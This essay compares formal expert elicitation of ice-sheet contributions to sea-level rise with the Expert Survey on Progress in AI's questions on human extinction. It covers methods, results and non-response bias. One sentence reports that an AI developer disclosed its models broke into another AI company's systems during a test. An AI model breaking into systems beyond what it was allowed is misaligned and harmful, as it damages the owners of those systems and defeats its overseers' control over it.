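# Structured expert elicitation for ice-sheet risk compared with surveys on catastrophic AI risk

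## What structured expert elicitation is and when it is used

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities for defined quantities and combining them by a stated rule. Regulators, health agencies and companies use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure in time and no trusted model can provide, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. It is at the formal end of a range of practices. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the informal end as an analyst asking a single expert for a best guess or consulting a few colleagues.

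Formal elicitation and surveys are two very different ways to put numbers on extreme risks. In 2018, specialists on the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets took part in a formal elicitation about how much the ice might add to sea level. The organisers could not settle the worst cases with the available models, so they turned to expert judgment. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who have published at leading AI venues, includes questions about the chance of human extinction. Those answers are not backed by a validated model either, and the survey does not test how well its respondents judge probabilities.

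### Probabilities, percentiles and tails

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly a person believes something, given all the evidence that person has. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician O'Hagan (2019) traces the idea back at least to Frank Ramsey's work of 1926. Morgan, in the lecture slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, says such probabilities must still obey the laws of probability and converge on observed frequencies where a long record of identical events exists. He also explains that words are too imprecise to replace numbers. When members of a science advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they attached to it varied across four orders of magnitude.

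Most elicitations ask for percentiles. Take an invented harbour town whose sea wall stands 100 cm above today's highest tides. The council asks an oceanographer how far those tides will have risen by 2100, and she gives three figures:

| Percentile | Her estimate of the rise | Position of the water |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 15 cm | 85 cm below the top of the wall |
| 50th (the median) | 40 cm | 60 cm below the top |
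| 95th | 130 cm | 30 cm above the top |

A percentile is the value that a quantity has a stated chance of staying below. The expert thinks the rise is as likely to be above 40 cm as below it, and a council that read only that figure would leave the wall alone. But she also gives a 5% chance to a rise of more than 130 cm, which would flood the harbour front. The chance of water coming over the wall is therefore between 5% and 50%. Narrowing that range would require an assumption about how the probability is spread between her three figures.

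The tail is the extreme, improbable end of the distribution, here anything above 130 cm. A second oceanographer could agree with all three of her figures and still think the last 5% extends to four metres, while she thinks it ends at one and a half. If damage rises steeply with water height, much of the expected damage may come from the tail.

People find it hard to judge the upper end of a probability distribution. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course for an upper bound on the time of a taxi ride to Heathrow that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. One group was first asked for a time they were 95% confident the ride would beat, and the other for a time they were "almost sure" it would beat. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. O'Hagan notes that this was one small sample, but people asked for a 95th percentile may sometimes give little more than a value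 they consider very high.

### What a model supplies, and when to ask experts

A process model is a computer model that calculates an outcome from the physical or causal steps that produce it. For the harbour town, it would simulate ocean warming, the expansion of the water and the melting of ice on land. Process models are useful because researchers can trace any result to a cause, change an assumption and run the model again, or start it in the past and compare its output with measurements.

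If modellers leave out a mechanism, such as the collapse of ice cliffs, no number of runs will show its effect, and the spread between runs will understate how uncertain the future is. Checking a model against measurements is also less informative when the future may hold conditions that nobody has observed. Ice-sheet researchers faced both problems. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper that works with the ice-sheet elicitation, describes considerable advances in models and observations after 2013, along with growing recognition that the models' predictive power was severely limited.

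In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues argue that elicitation has an advantage over purely model-driven methods because experts can allow for processes they know a model lacks. Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke (2016), in *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change*, describe expert judgment as an unavoidable part of process-based models themselves. They call for formal ways of combining the two so that others can see and reproduce what the experts contributed.

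Elicitation does not suit every gap in knowledge. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reserves expert judgment for issues where data are sparse or do not apply, uncertainty is great, or the matter is too complex to model accurately. Colson and Cooke rule it out for quantities that can be observed and for fields without relevant science and related measurements, such as the behaviour of a god. Morgan adds that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research, though it can help when a decision must be made before the research is finished. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) treats the result as a temporary summary of limited knowledge.

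Morgan's more awkward condition is that somebody must have predictive expertise. People can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for forecasting it, and he grows more doubtful the more an outcome depends on individual and social behaviour. The ice-sheet question meets this condition fairly well, because once the amount of warming is fixed, the rest is physics. Even there, predictive expertise is not assured. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* lists the conditions for useful expert probabilities (suitable experts, a proper procedure, known data to calibrate against) and says they are hard to meet for poorly understood processes that nobody has observed. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe either, and whether one happens would also depend heavily on what companies and governments do, so by Morgan's condition it is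 the harder of the two questions to put to experts.

### Surveys and elicitations

An opinion survey is a questionnaire sent to a sample of a population to learn what its members think, without testing how well they judge probabilities. An elicitation is meant to produce a probability distribution that a decision-maker can defend. Both can involve asking a scientist for the probability of an event, but they differ in how the organisers choose participants and what they do with the answers.

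Cooke and Goossens, two risk analysts who worked together at Delft University of Technology, call the survey's goal a census and quote NRC guidance on earthquake hazards as an example. If one member of a panel of five is an outlier in the wider profession, the guidance suggests that one might give that person a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 to represent the profession, even while regarding the opinion as no less credible than the others. This correctly reflects how common the opinion is, but an engineer wants to know how hard the ground will shake, and the number of people who share a view is weak evidence that it is right.

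Cooke's goal is "rational consensus". Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that experts and organisers commit to a scientific method for combining the answers before anyone knows the combined result. The experts need not end up agreeing with one another, and the panel need not represent the profession as a whole. Morgan, for example, picks his panels to cover all the major schools of thought, which a random sample could easily miss.

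Surveys and expert panels are useful for different purposes. A large survey can show how common a worry is in a field and how opinion changes from year to year, which a panel of eight cannot. But surveys are prone to non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not, while panel members may be poor judges of their own uncertainty. Readers make a mistake when they treat a survey's median answer as the best available probability of an event, because the survey measures only what people think.

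### The steps of an elicitation

The steps below follow the usual order, but protocols differ, and Knol and colleagues warn that in practice the work often returns to earlier steps. Most of the examples come from Colson and Cooke's account of a study by Rothlisberger and colleagues, which estimated how much invasive species carried in by ocean-going ships had cost the North American Great Lakes region.

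1. The organisers choose experts. O'Hagan advises four to eight, enough to cover the range of opinion in most fields. The Great Lakes team found nine, through the literature and the recommendations of senior researchers.
2. They define the questions tightly enough that every expert answers the same one. The Great Lakes team asked about measurable things, such as pounds of fish landed commercially in 2025, both as matters stood and in a world where the ships had never brought the species in.
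3. Training in probability comes next, and it matters more than one might expect. The European Food Safety Authority once sent its experts detailed written instructions by email. Their answers made it clear that they had either not read them or not fully understood them.
4. The organisers score the experts on seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organisers know or will soon know. The Great Lakes team used thirteen, on figures for 2006 that US agencies had yet to publish, so the scoring had to wait for the reports.
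5. The experts give their distributions for the target questions, whose answers are unknown. Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, because people who begin from one figure tend to adjust too little away from it.
6. They discuss, in some protocols. Under the Sheffield method (SHELF) each expert first writes down a private judgment, and then the group argues the differences out with a facilitator and settles on a shared distribution. Cooke's method keeps the judgments separate, though some organisers hold a discussion beforehand to clear up ambiguities.
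7. The organisers pool the answers into one distribution. In Cooke's method, the Classical Model, the seed scores determine how much each expert counts. Only two of the nine Great Lakes experts ended up with any weight.
8. They report the result along with the questions and the rule for combining answers, so that outsiders can check the work. For sport fishing the Great Lakes study gave a median loss of $106 million a year, with a 5% chance of more than $800 million.

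The sport-fishing result is similar to the sea-wall example. A reader who saw only the median loss would miss a one-in-twenty chance of a loss more than seven times as large.

### From reactor safety to climate science

According to Knol and colleagues, formal elicitation arose in systems theory and decision analysis around the middle of the twentieth century. One of the first methods was Delphi, in which experts answer in several rounds and, between rounds, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons.

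Structured expert elicitation got much of its present form from work on nuclear safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission, whose job was to promote nuclear power, hoped to reassure people that a serious accident was improbable. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the commission's engineers lacked both the data and an accepted method to show this for most of the 1960s. Fault trees, which aerospace engineers had developed, let analysts calculate the probability of a long chain of equipment failures. Where failure records were thin, the analysts used expert judgment. Colson and Cooke describe the resulting study of 1975 as the first attempt to standardise the use of such judgment. Its sponsors documented the process, opened it to scientific review, and found that the experts differed widely. The study was criticised so harshly that the NRC disavowed its executive summary, and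 only the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 restored the study's standing.

Later work tried to correct flaws in the method. In 1988, Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts against known data. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) set out principles for a new round of reactor studies in the 1980s. In answer to earlier critics, it called for diverse experts, training against known biases, and complete documentation. During the 1990s, the European Commission and the NRC jointly studied the consequences of nuclear accidents, and Cooke and Goossens (1999) wrote up the procedure in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*.

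An early study of climate change to the year 2000, from the US National Defense University, relied largely on two expert panels. Policy-makers in several countries apparently read it, but *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* (Stewart and Glantz) found that nobody had critically reviewed how it elicited and analysed the panels' judgments. Later researchers built instead on *Subjective judgements by climate experts* (Morgan and Keith, 1995), which covered topics including the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face about three scenarios. All 14 named the behaviour of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperature.

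Morgan generally prefers to keep the experts' distributions separate. He argues that if two experts hold different theories of how the system works, an average of their answers may not represent anyone's judgment. In Cooke's tradition, which the ice-sheet study followed, analysts score the experts and then pool their distributions.

### Three standards

Three standards let us compare the ice-sheet elicitation with the AI survey part by part. The first is that each question has one clear meaning. If two experts read a question differently, the gap between their numbers reflects both their different readings and their disagreement about the world, and no later calculation can separate the two.

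The second is that the experts have answered questions with known answers, called seed questions. Hanea and Nane call this empirical control and treat it as essential to the Classical Model. They report that some in the field would not call a protocol "structured" without it, while others accept methods such as SHELF that are rigorous in other ways. Empirical control assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions, and this assumption can fail if the seed questions are poorly chosen.

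The third is that somebody has checked how the pooling rule performs. Even giving every expert the same weight assumes that differences in experts' scores come from chance and will not persist. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call this the Random Expert Hypothesis in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, and test it on a database of 49 studies.

The second and third standards lean towards Cooke's school, but the evidence is not strong enough to require everyone to follow it. O'Hagan holds that nobody can yet say which of the leading protocols is best. A proper trial would randomly assign many genuine experts to different protocols and use target questions whose answers later became known. He thinks the studies that favour Cooke's weights come closest to this, but they test predictions of further seed questions, not of the targets. In health economics, *Reference Case Methods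 for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also reports a lack of empirical evidence behind recommendations on almost every choice of method.

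## How ice-sheet experts were asked about sea-level rise

*An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) estimates that Greenland and Antarctica hold about 99.5% of the world's glacier ice, and that sea level would rise by some 65 metres if all of it melted. All projections for this century are far lower, but melting just one per cent of the ice would raise sea level by about 65 cm, more than half the height of the harbour town's sea wall.

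Glaciologists divide the ice into three sheets: Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, which is by far the largest. Each sheet gains ice from snowfall and loses it when meltwater runs off the surface and solid ice flows into the sea. Runoff depends mainly on air temperature, and modellers simulate it fairly well. The flow of solid ice is much harder to predict, and most of the argument about the worst cases concerns it.

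### Why the models could not supply the tail

Researchers began to measure whole ice sheets only in 1992, so they had about 25 years of satellite data when the 2018 panel met. Natural swings in the ocean and atmosphere around the ice can last longer than that, so when a glacier speeds up, it is hard to tell whether a long retreat has begun or the currents have changed temporarily. Neighbouring glaciers can also react quite differently to the same conditions.

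Modellers need to know the shape of the rock under the ice, how slippery it is, and how warm the water is beneath the floating margins, but they can observe only some of this directly. They also need very fine detail where the ice starts to float, because a coarse grid there can determine the model's result.

Models gave very different results for Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. Church, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *Sea Level Change*, reviewed them for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In one simulation the glacier retreated about 25 km and stopped. Another study found that it could either retreat a similarly limited distance or collapse completely from 2150 onwards. In a more sophisticated model it retreated about 100 km in 50 years. The review also describes an experiment in which several teams increased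 the melting under Antarctica's floating ice. Averaged over five models, an extra 2 metres of melting a year raised sea level by 7 cm by 2100, and an extra 20 metres a year raised it by 69 cm. These averages are only a rough guide because two of the models had no floating ice shelves.

### Two proposed runaway mechanisms

About three quarters of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level. In many places the rock slopes down towards the interior. Near the coast the ice thins until it floats, and glaciologists call the boundary between resting and floating ice the grounding line. The floating part, the ice shelf, can hold back the ice behind it by pressing against the sides of a bay.

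Marine ice-sheet instability can begin when warmer seawater melts the shelf from below and the grounding line moves slightly inland. Because the bed slopes down inland, the line is now in deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. In the theoretical analysis that Church and colleagues summarise, ice that is 10% thicker at the grounding line flows out about 60% faster. The extra outflow thins the ice and sets more of it afloat, so the line retreats again into still thicker ice. This retreat can continue without further warming until the line reaches bed that rises inland. West Antarctica holds enough ice on beds that slope down inland to raise sea level by about 3.3 metres.

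The theory is simplest when ice flows in one dimension, but other effects can slow the retreat of real glaciers. An ice shelf in a narrow bay drags against the side walls. As the ice sheet shrinks, its gravity pulls less seawater towards it and the rock beneath it rebounds, so the water at the grounding line gets shallower. Either the drag or the shallower water might halt a retreat that has already begun.

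Marine ice-cliff instability, the other mechanism, usually starts when warm air melts the surface of an ice shelf. Meltwater collects in ponds and helps cracks cut all the way through the shelf, which then breaks up. The Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed this way within two months in 2002. Glaciers behind the lost part of the shelf then flowed two to eight times faster, while those behind the surviving part did not speed up.

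The ice-cliff hypothesis adds that, once the shelf has gone, the cliff of ice left at the edge of the ocean collapses under its own weight if it is tall enough, exposing another cliff behind it. Where the bed deepens inland, the next cliff may be taller, and the ice front could retreat much faster than it would through flow alone. *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability*, a 2019 reanalysis, reports that nobody has observed this instability in the modern era.

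DeConto and Pollard made the hypothesis prominent in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (2016), where they tried to explain past sea levels as well as project future ones. Between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, the sea stood 6 to 9.3 metres higher than today, although the world was at most about 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation. DeConto and Pollard point out that the ice-sheet models used for projections had difficulty reproducing such a high sea level. Their own model, which included shelf break-up and cliff collapse, projected more than a metre of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100 and 15 metres by 2500 if emissions continued unabated.

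### What the IPCC did with rapid ice flow

IPCC (2007) left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its main projections, which gave a sea-level rise of 18 to 38 cm by the 2090s for the lowest emissions scenario and 26 to 59 cm for the highest. These figures assumed that the recent speed-up of some glaciers would persist unchanged. As an illustration, the report also included a case in which the extra flow grew in step with global temperature, which added 10 to 20 cm to the upper end. The report said that it could not assess how likely either case was. Its technical summary attributed this to the lack of models for some key processes behind rapid ice loss.

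The exclusion was easy to miss. The summary table included it in a heading, but RealClimate (2007), a climate science blog, had to correct mistaken accounts of the results and warn that the range up to 59 cm was "not the full story". The ranges described the spread of model results. They looked like 5th and 95th percentiles, but the IPCC did not claim that sea level had a 90% chance of falling inside them.

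By 2013, Church and colleagues had enough research to include rapid flow. For Antarctica, they used a statistical extrapolation of current ice loss, which gave a 90% range from a 2 cm fall in sea level to an 18.5 cm rise by 2100. They called this range only "likely", which in IPCC usage means a chance of at least 66%, because the extrapolation left out the large increases in flow that marine ice-sheet instability might cause.

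They gave a size but no numerical probability for sea-level rise above the likely range. They had medium confidence that a collapse of the marine parts of Antarctica would add no more than "several tenths of a meter" during the century. They thought such a collapse improbable, partly because summers over the big ice shelves would stay too cold for much surface melting and any ocean-driven retreat might come late in the century. These are also expert judgments, but the chapter presents them as arguments, without percentiles. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall would learn that there might be up to a one-in-three chance of a rise outside the likely range, but not how much of that chance lay above the range or how far above it the rise could go.

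### The 2012 elicitation

Bamber and Aspinall tried to fill the gap left by the 2007 assessment. In 2010 they invited 26 leading experts to give detailed judgments about the ice sheets. Fourteen responded, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity, and the analysts used Cooke's Classical Model to weight the experts. The analysts had only four seed questions and said they would have liked more.

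The pooled median estimate of the ice-sheet contribution in 2100 was 5.4 mm a year, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm a year or more. To turn these rates into a total, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the contribution would increase linearly from its recent rate of 0.9 mm a year. For the median, this means an average of a little over 3 mm a year for 90 years. Their total was 29 cm, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. The total depends on the linear assumption, because an ice sheet that changed little until 2080 and then began to collapse could reach the same final rate with a much smaller total.

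The experts were asked twice, in 2010 and 2012, and their pooled answers were stable, with a correlation of 0.988 between the two rounds. The central estimate for West Antarctica hardly changed, but the upper limit of that estimate rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year. Bamber and Aspinall took this as a sign that more experts thought a major instability could begin this century. The panel could not settle whether the recent ice loss belonged to a long-term trend. Its weighted probability moved from 34% in 2010 to 50% in 2012, which favors neither answer.

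In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, de Vries and van de Wal objected that the experts disagreed strongly and that the published analysis largely did not discuss this. They also believed that the experts' ratings of their own expertise had affected the weights. In *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that the questionnaire asked for self-ratings but the analysis did not use them.

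### The 2018 workshops

The later study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), was larger and had a stricter procedure. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team that wrote it included Cooke, who invented the weighting method, and Aspinall, one of the method's most experienced users.

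The organisers looked for people who had published on ice sheets in roughly the previous five years and had worked on projects such as NASA's SeaRISE model comparison. They wanted a balance of age, gender and specialism, and tried to avoid taking several people from the same research group. In their experience, a panel needs about six experts, and adding more than 20 brings little benefit.

Twenty-two experts took part, 13 in Washington, DC, in January 2018 and nine near London in February. Nine others were invited but did not attend, four because they could not and five because they did not wish to. The participation rate was 71%, compared with 54% in the first round of the earlier study. Non-response can still bias a panel this small, particularly if the people who declined were sceptical of putting probabilities on the question.

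Each workshop lasted two days and followed the same protocol:

1. Before the workshop, the experts received a briefing note with the aims, sample questions and an account of how the analysts would score and combine their answers.
2. On the first day the group discussed the target questions to clear up ambiguities. Each expert then answered in private, without a time limit. Most needed six to eight hours in total for the seed questions, the target questions and a set of questions about their reasons.
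3. That evening the analysts computed provisional results, once with equal weights and once with performance weights.
4. On the second day the experts saw these results, discussed them and had a chance to revise. Few changed anything.

The order of steps 2 and 4 gives some protection against a dominant personality, because nobody had to defend a number in front of colleagues before writing it down. The lack of revisions is harder to interpret. The experts may have thought their answers through, or they may have been reluctant to change them after seeing the group's figures.

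The experts estimated snowfall, runoff and solid-ice discharge for each ice sheet at four dates from 2050 to 2300, under two warming paths. One path levelled off in 2100 at 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and the other at 5 °C. The organisers fixed the temperature to keep opinions about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet out of the answers about ice. The experts also judged how far extreme losses would tend to occur together.

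Only eight of the 22 experts, six from the American panel and two from the European, scored well enough on the seed questions to receive any weight in the published figures. The organisers removed judgments from two experts who had misread part of the framework.

A different team might have picked different experts and got a different answer. European authorities once tested this for nuclear accidents by having two teams recruit separate panels under the same protocol, and the results converged strongly. The ice-sheet study had only one team, but Bamber and colleagues report good general agreement between its American and European panels.

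### What the panel estimated

The table gives the panel's estimates of sea-level rise by 2100, in centimetres above the level in 2000. A negative number means that an ice sheet grows because it gains more from snowfall than it loses.

| Source of the rise | Median at +2 °C | 5th to 95th percentile at +2 °C | Median at +5 °C | 5th to 95th percentile at +5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 13 | 2 to 57 | 23 | 2 to 99 |
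| West Antarctica | 8 | −3 to 44 | 18 | −5 to 93 |
| East Antarctica | 0 | −8 to 12 | 2 | −11 to 46 |
| All three ice sheets | 26 | 3 to 81 | 51 | 7 to 178 |
| Total sea-level rise | 69 | 36 to 126 | 111 | 62 to 238 |

The rows do not sum because all three ice sheets are unlikely to reach their 95th percentiles together. For the last row, the analysts combined the panel's figures with existing, mostly model-based projections for mountain glaciers, water stored on land and the expansion of seawater. At +5 °C, the 90% range for total rise extends above two metres, and the 99th percentile is 329 cm.

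At +5 °C, the 95th percentile for the ice-sheet contribution is more than three times the median. Greenland supplies about half of the average contribution, 33 of 67 cm. In the worst tenth of outcomes, the average contribution is 194 cm, of which Greenland supplies only 60 cm and the two Antarctic sheets supply 134 cm. The panel's moderate outcomes therefore come largely from melting in Greenland, while its extreme ones depend on Antarctic ice sliding into the sea. The gap between the median and the 95th percentile widens after 2100. By 2200, at +5 °C, the median ice-sheet contribution is 1.3 metres and the 95th percentile is 7.5 metres.

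The IPCC's 2013 figures were much lower than the experts'. For its high-emissions scenario, they imply a likely range for the ice sheets of 6 to 35 cm by 2100, with a median of 19 cm. Bamber and colleagues treat "likely" as the range from the 17th to the 83rd percentile. After adjusting for the difference in warming, they put the experts' 83rd percentile at 94 cm, almost three times as high as the IPCC's. They had to estimate the IPCC's 35 cm by adding the upper ends of its separate components, which probably makes the IPCC range too wide, so the real gap may be larger. For low emissions, the two medians are only 8 cm apart, but the 83rd percentile is 51 cm for the experts and 25 cm for the IPCC.

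### Why the uncertainty grew between 2012 and 2018

The range of estimates widened between the 2012 and 2018 studies, although more research usually narrows an estimate. The 2012 study had a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm, for warming that its experts expected to reach about 3.5 °C. The closest figures from 2018, given by Bamber and colleagues, are 18 and 73 cm at +2 °C, and 43 and 170 cm at +5 °C. (These are 8 cm below the figures in the table because they leave out the ice loss already under way around 2000.) Averaging the two scenarios gives a crude estimate for +3.5 °C, with a median of about 30 cm and a 95th percentile of about 120 cm. Adding the 8 cm back raises both figures, but the 95th percentile still increased much more than the median between the two studies.

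Part of the explanation is that scientists had identified more processes that could affect ice loss. Between the two studies, modellers worked on cliff collapse, the darkening of Greenland's surface by dust and algae, and the rebound of rock under shrinking ice. Some of these processes would speed up the loss and others would slow it, and nobody could say with confidence how strong they were. Learning about a process that earlier models left out can therefore widen experts' uncertainty range. Bamber and colleagues call this "negative learning". *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* uses the same term for sea-level assessments in general, which have diverged over recent decades as the physics improved.

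Observations also changed some experts' views. Eighteen of the 22 now thought that the accelerating ice loss from Greenland was largely or entirely a response to outside forcing, such as a warming climate. Bamber and colleagues describe this as a significant shift since 2012. The experts were as divided as before on West Antarctica. Seven attributed the acceleration there mainly to natural variability, seven leaned towards outside forcing, and eight gave the two equal weight.

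But some of the widening may have come from differences between the studies, which used different panels, target questions and temperature scenarios, and handled the links between ice sheets differently. The same people answered the same questions in 2010 and 2012, so those two rounds are a cleaner comparison. They show a smaller shift in the same direction, with the middle almost unchanged and the upper tail slightly longer.

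### Did the panel echo the ice-cliff papers?

An obvious objection is that the experts had all read the same alarming paper, by DeConto and Pollard. They met about two years after it came out, and DeConto sat on the Washington panel. Bamber and colleagues partly concede this. They think the rather high estimates probably reflect recent work on Antarctica's past and on new feedbacks, including cliff collapse. If so, the 22 experts' estimates are not independent of one another.

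The panel's estimates suggest that it discounted DeConto and Pollard's paper heavily. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms*, which compares Antarctic projections for 2100, lists their average contribution as 64 cm or 105 cm, depending on which estimate of ancient sea level they fitted their model to. The panel's average for West and East Antarctica at +5 °C comes to 33 cm. The experts had also read, and in some cases written, papers with much lower numbers. The same comparison lists a 2015 study led by Catherine Ritz, a member of the European panel, with a 90% range from −2 to 30 cm.

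The objection is harder to dismiss for the tail. Antarctica supplies more than two thirds of the water in the panel's worst tenth of outcomes, so assigning even a low probability to cliff collapse could have raised the 95th percentile a good deal while barely moving the median. The literature on this point was also changing. Clark (2015) reported that marine ice-sheet instability might already have started in parts of West Antarctica but would affect only a limited number of glaciers this century, which made a large addition to the IPCC's likely range less probable. A year later, results from DeConto and Pollard suggested the opposite. The ice hardly changed between 2015 and 2018, but a panel that met in 2015 might well have produced a shorter tail than the 2018 panel did.

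*Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability*, a 2019 statistical reanalysis of the uncertainties in DeConto and Pollard's model, appeared too late for the workshops. It found that the projections with cliff collapse were skewed towards lower values than the original paper had suggested. It also found that cliff collapse was not needed to reproduce ancient sea levels or the ice loss of recent decades, which weakens the main argument for including it. Without cliff collapse, every 95th percentile for Antarctica's contribution to sea level in 2100 was below 43 cm.

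Bamber and colleagues compared their Antarctic results with this study. At +5 °C the panel's distribution fell between the versions with and without cliff collapse, with its median closer to the version without. Experts who thought cliff collapse improbable but possible would be expected to give roughly this result. If the mechanism is wrong, the panel's 95th percentile of 93 cm for West Antarctica alone looks too high, unless some other process can move the ice as fast. If DeConto and Pollard's original projections were close to the truth, the chance of reaching 178 cm from all the ice sheets at +5 °C would be much higher than one in twenty.

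Scientists cannot yet determine from measurements which of these tails is right. In *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, researchers fitted an Antarctic model to earlier expert assessments, then added evidence from ancient climates and modern instruments. In one version, the added evidence changed the 90% range for 2100 from 14 to 55 cm to 15 to 55 cm. The projections changed considerably depending on how the researchers interpreted the tails of the experts' distributions.

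## Who has been asked about catastrophic AI risk and what they answered

Most of the 22 ice-sheet experts spent six to eight hours on their answers. ESPAI participants spend about 15 minutes, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. ESPAI's size makes up for some of this difference in time. AI Impacts has collected answers from thousands of researchers and has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so it can track changes of opinion that a single workshop would miss.

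### Four rounds of ESPAI

In the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher and 26% put it at 25% or higher, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The researchers answered in December 2024, before OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, one of the events that, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report, brought fears of an AI catastrophe to a wide public.

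AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Through 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since then it has invited authors from five conferences and a journal.

In 2016 the survey had only an indirect question about extinction. Respondents assumed that machines would eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad", which was unchanged in 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10% over the same period.

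AI Impacts added two direct questions about extinction in 2022 and a third, about extinction within a set period, in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes both rounds in detail. For 2023 the team collected the names of people who had published at the six venues during 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. Of the messages sent, 1,607 bounced, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, which is 15% of those the team could reach (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Everyone who got that far in the survey received the question about machine intelligence, then one of the three direct questions, chosen at random for each person.

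| What respondents judged in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

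Respondents were assigned questions at random, so differences between the results for the three direct versions come from the wording or from chance. AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similar outcome, however the question is worded. It also concedes that nobody knows how much of that 5% is literal extinction, because the direct questions include disempowerment and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

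Individual answers varied widely around the medians. About 42% of the 2023 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, while 38% gave it at least 10%. Nearly half of those who expected good outcomes overall still gave an extremely bad one a probability of 5% or more.

A small shift in opinion was enough to raise the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. About 47% of the people who got a direct question did so in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. The mean for the general version of the question rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Some of the movement may also come from a change in whose responses were included. AI Impacts removed nearly a quarter of the 2,052 responses it received in 2024 because it had invited those people by mistake.

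### Who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. In 2024 the response rate was lower, at 10% of 19,874 addresses. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results from *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on an online forum, a reader replied that many AI researchers are not worried about the risks, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. If that is right, worried researchers are overrepresented in the sample and its median is too high.

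Grace and colleagues reply that response rates of this size are normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. But a normal response rate can still give a biased sample, and the steps the organisers took to address this are a better defence of ESPAI.

The survey's organisers kept the invitation vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Some recipients could still have guessed that the survey would ask about risk, because the invitation linked to earlier rounds and a few people presumably recognised the organisers' names. Those who opened the survey could look at three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned human extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at questions left without answering any.

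The organisers also paid participants, to attract researchers with no particular interest in the subject. In a pilot, they offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The offer raised participation enough that they extended it to everyone.

In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the direct question had belonged to the least worried part of the sample. This defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

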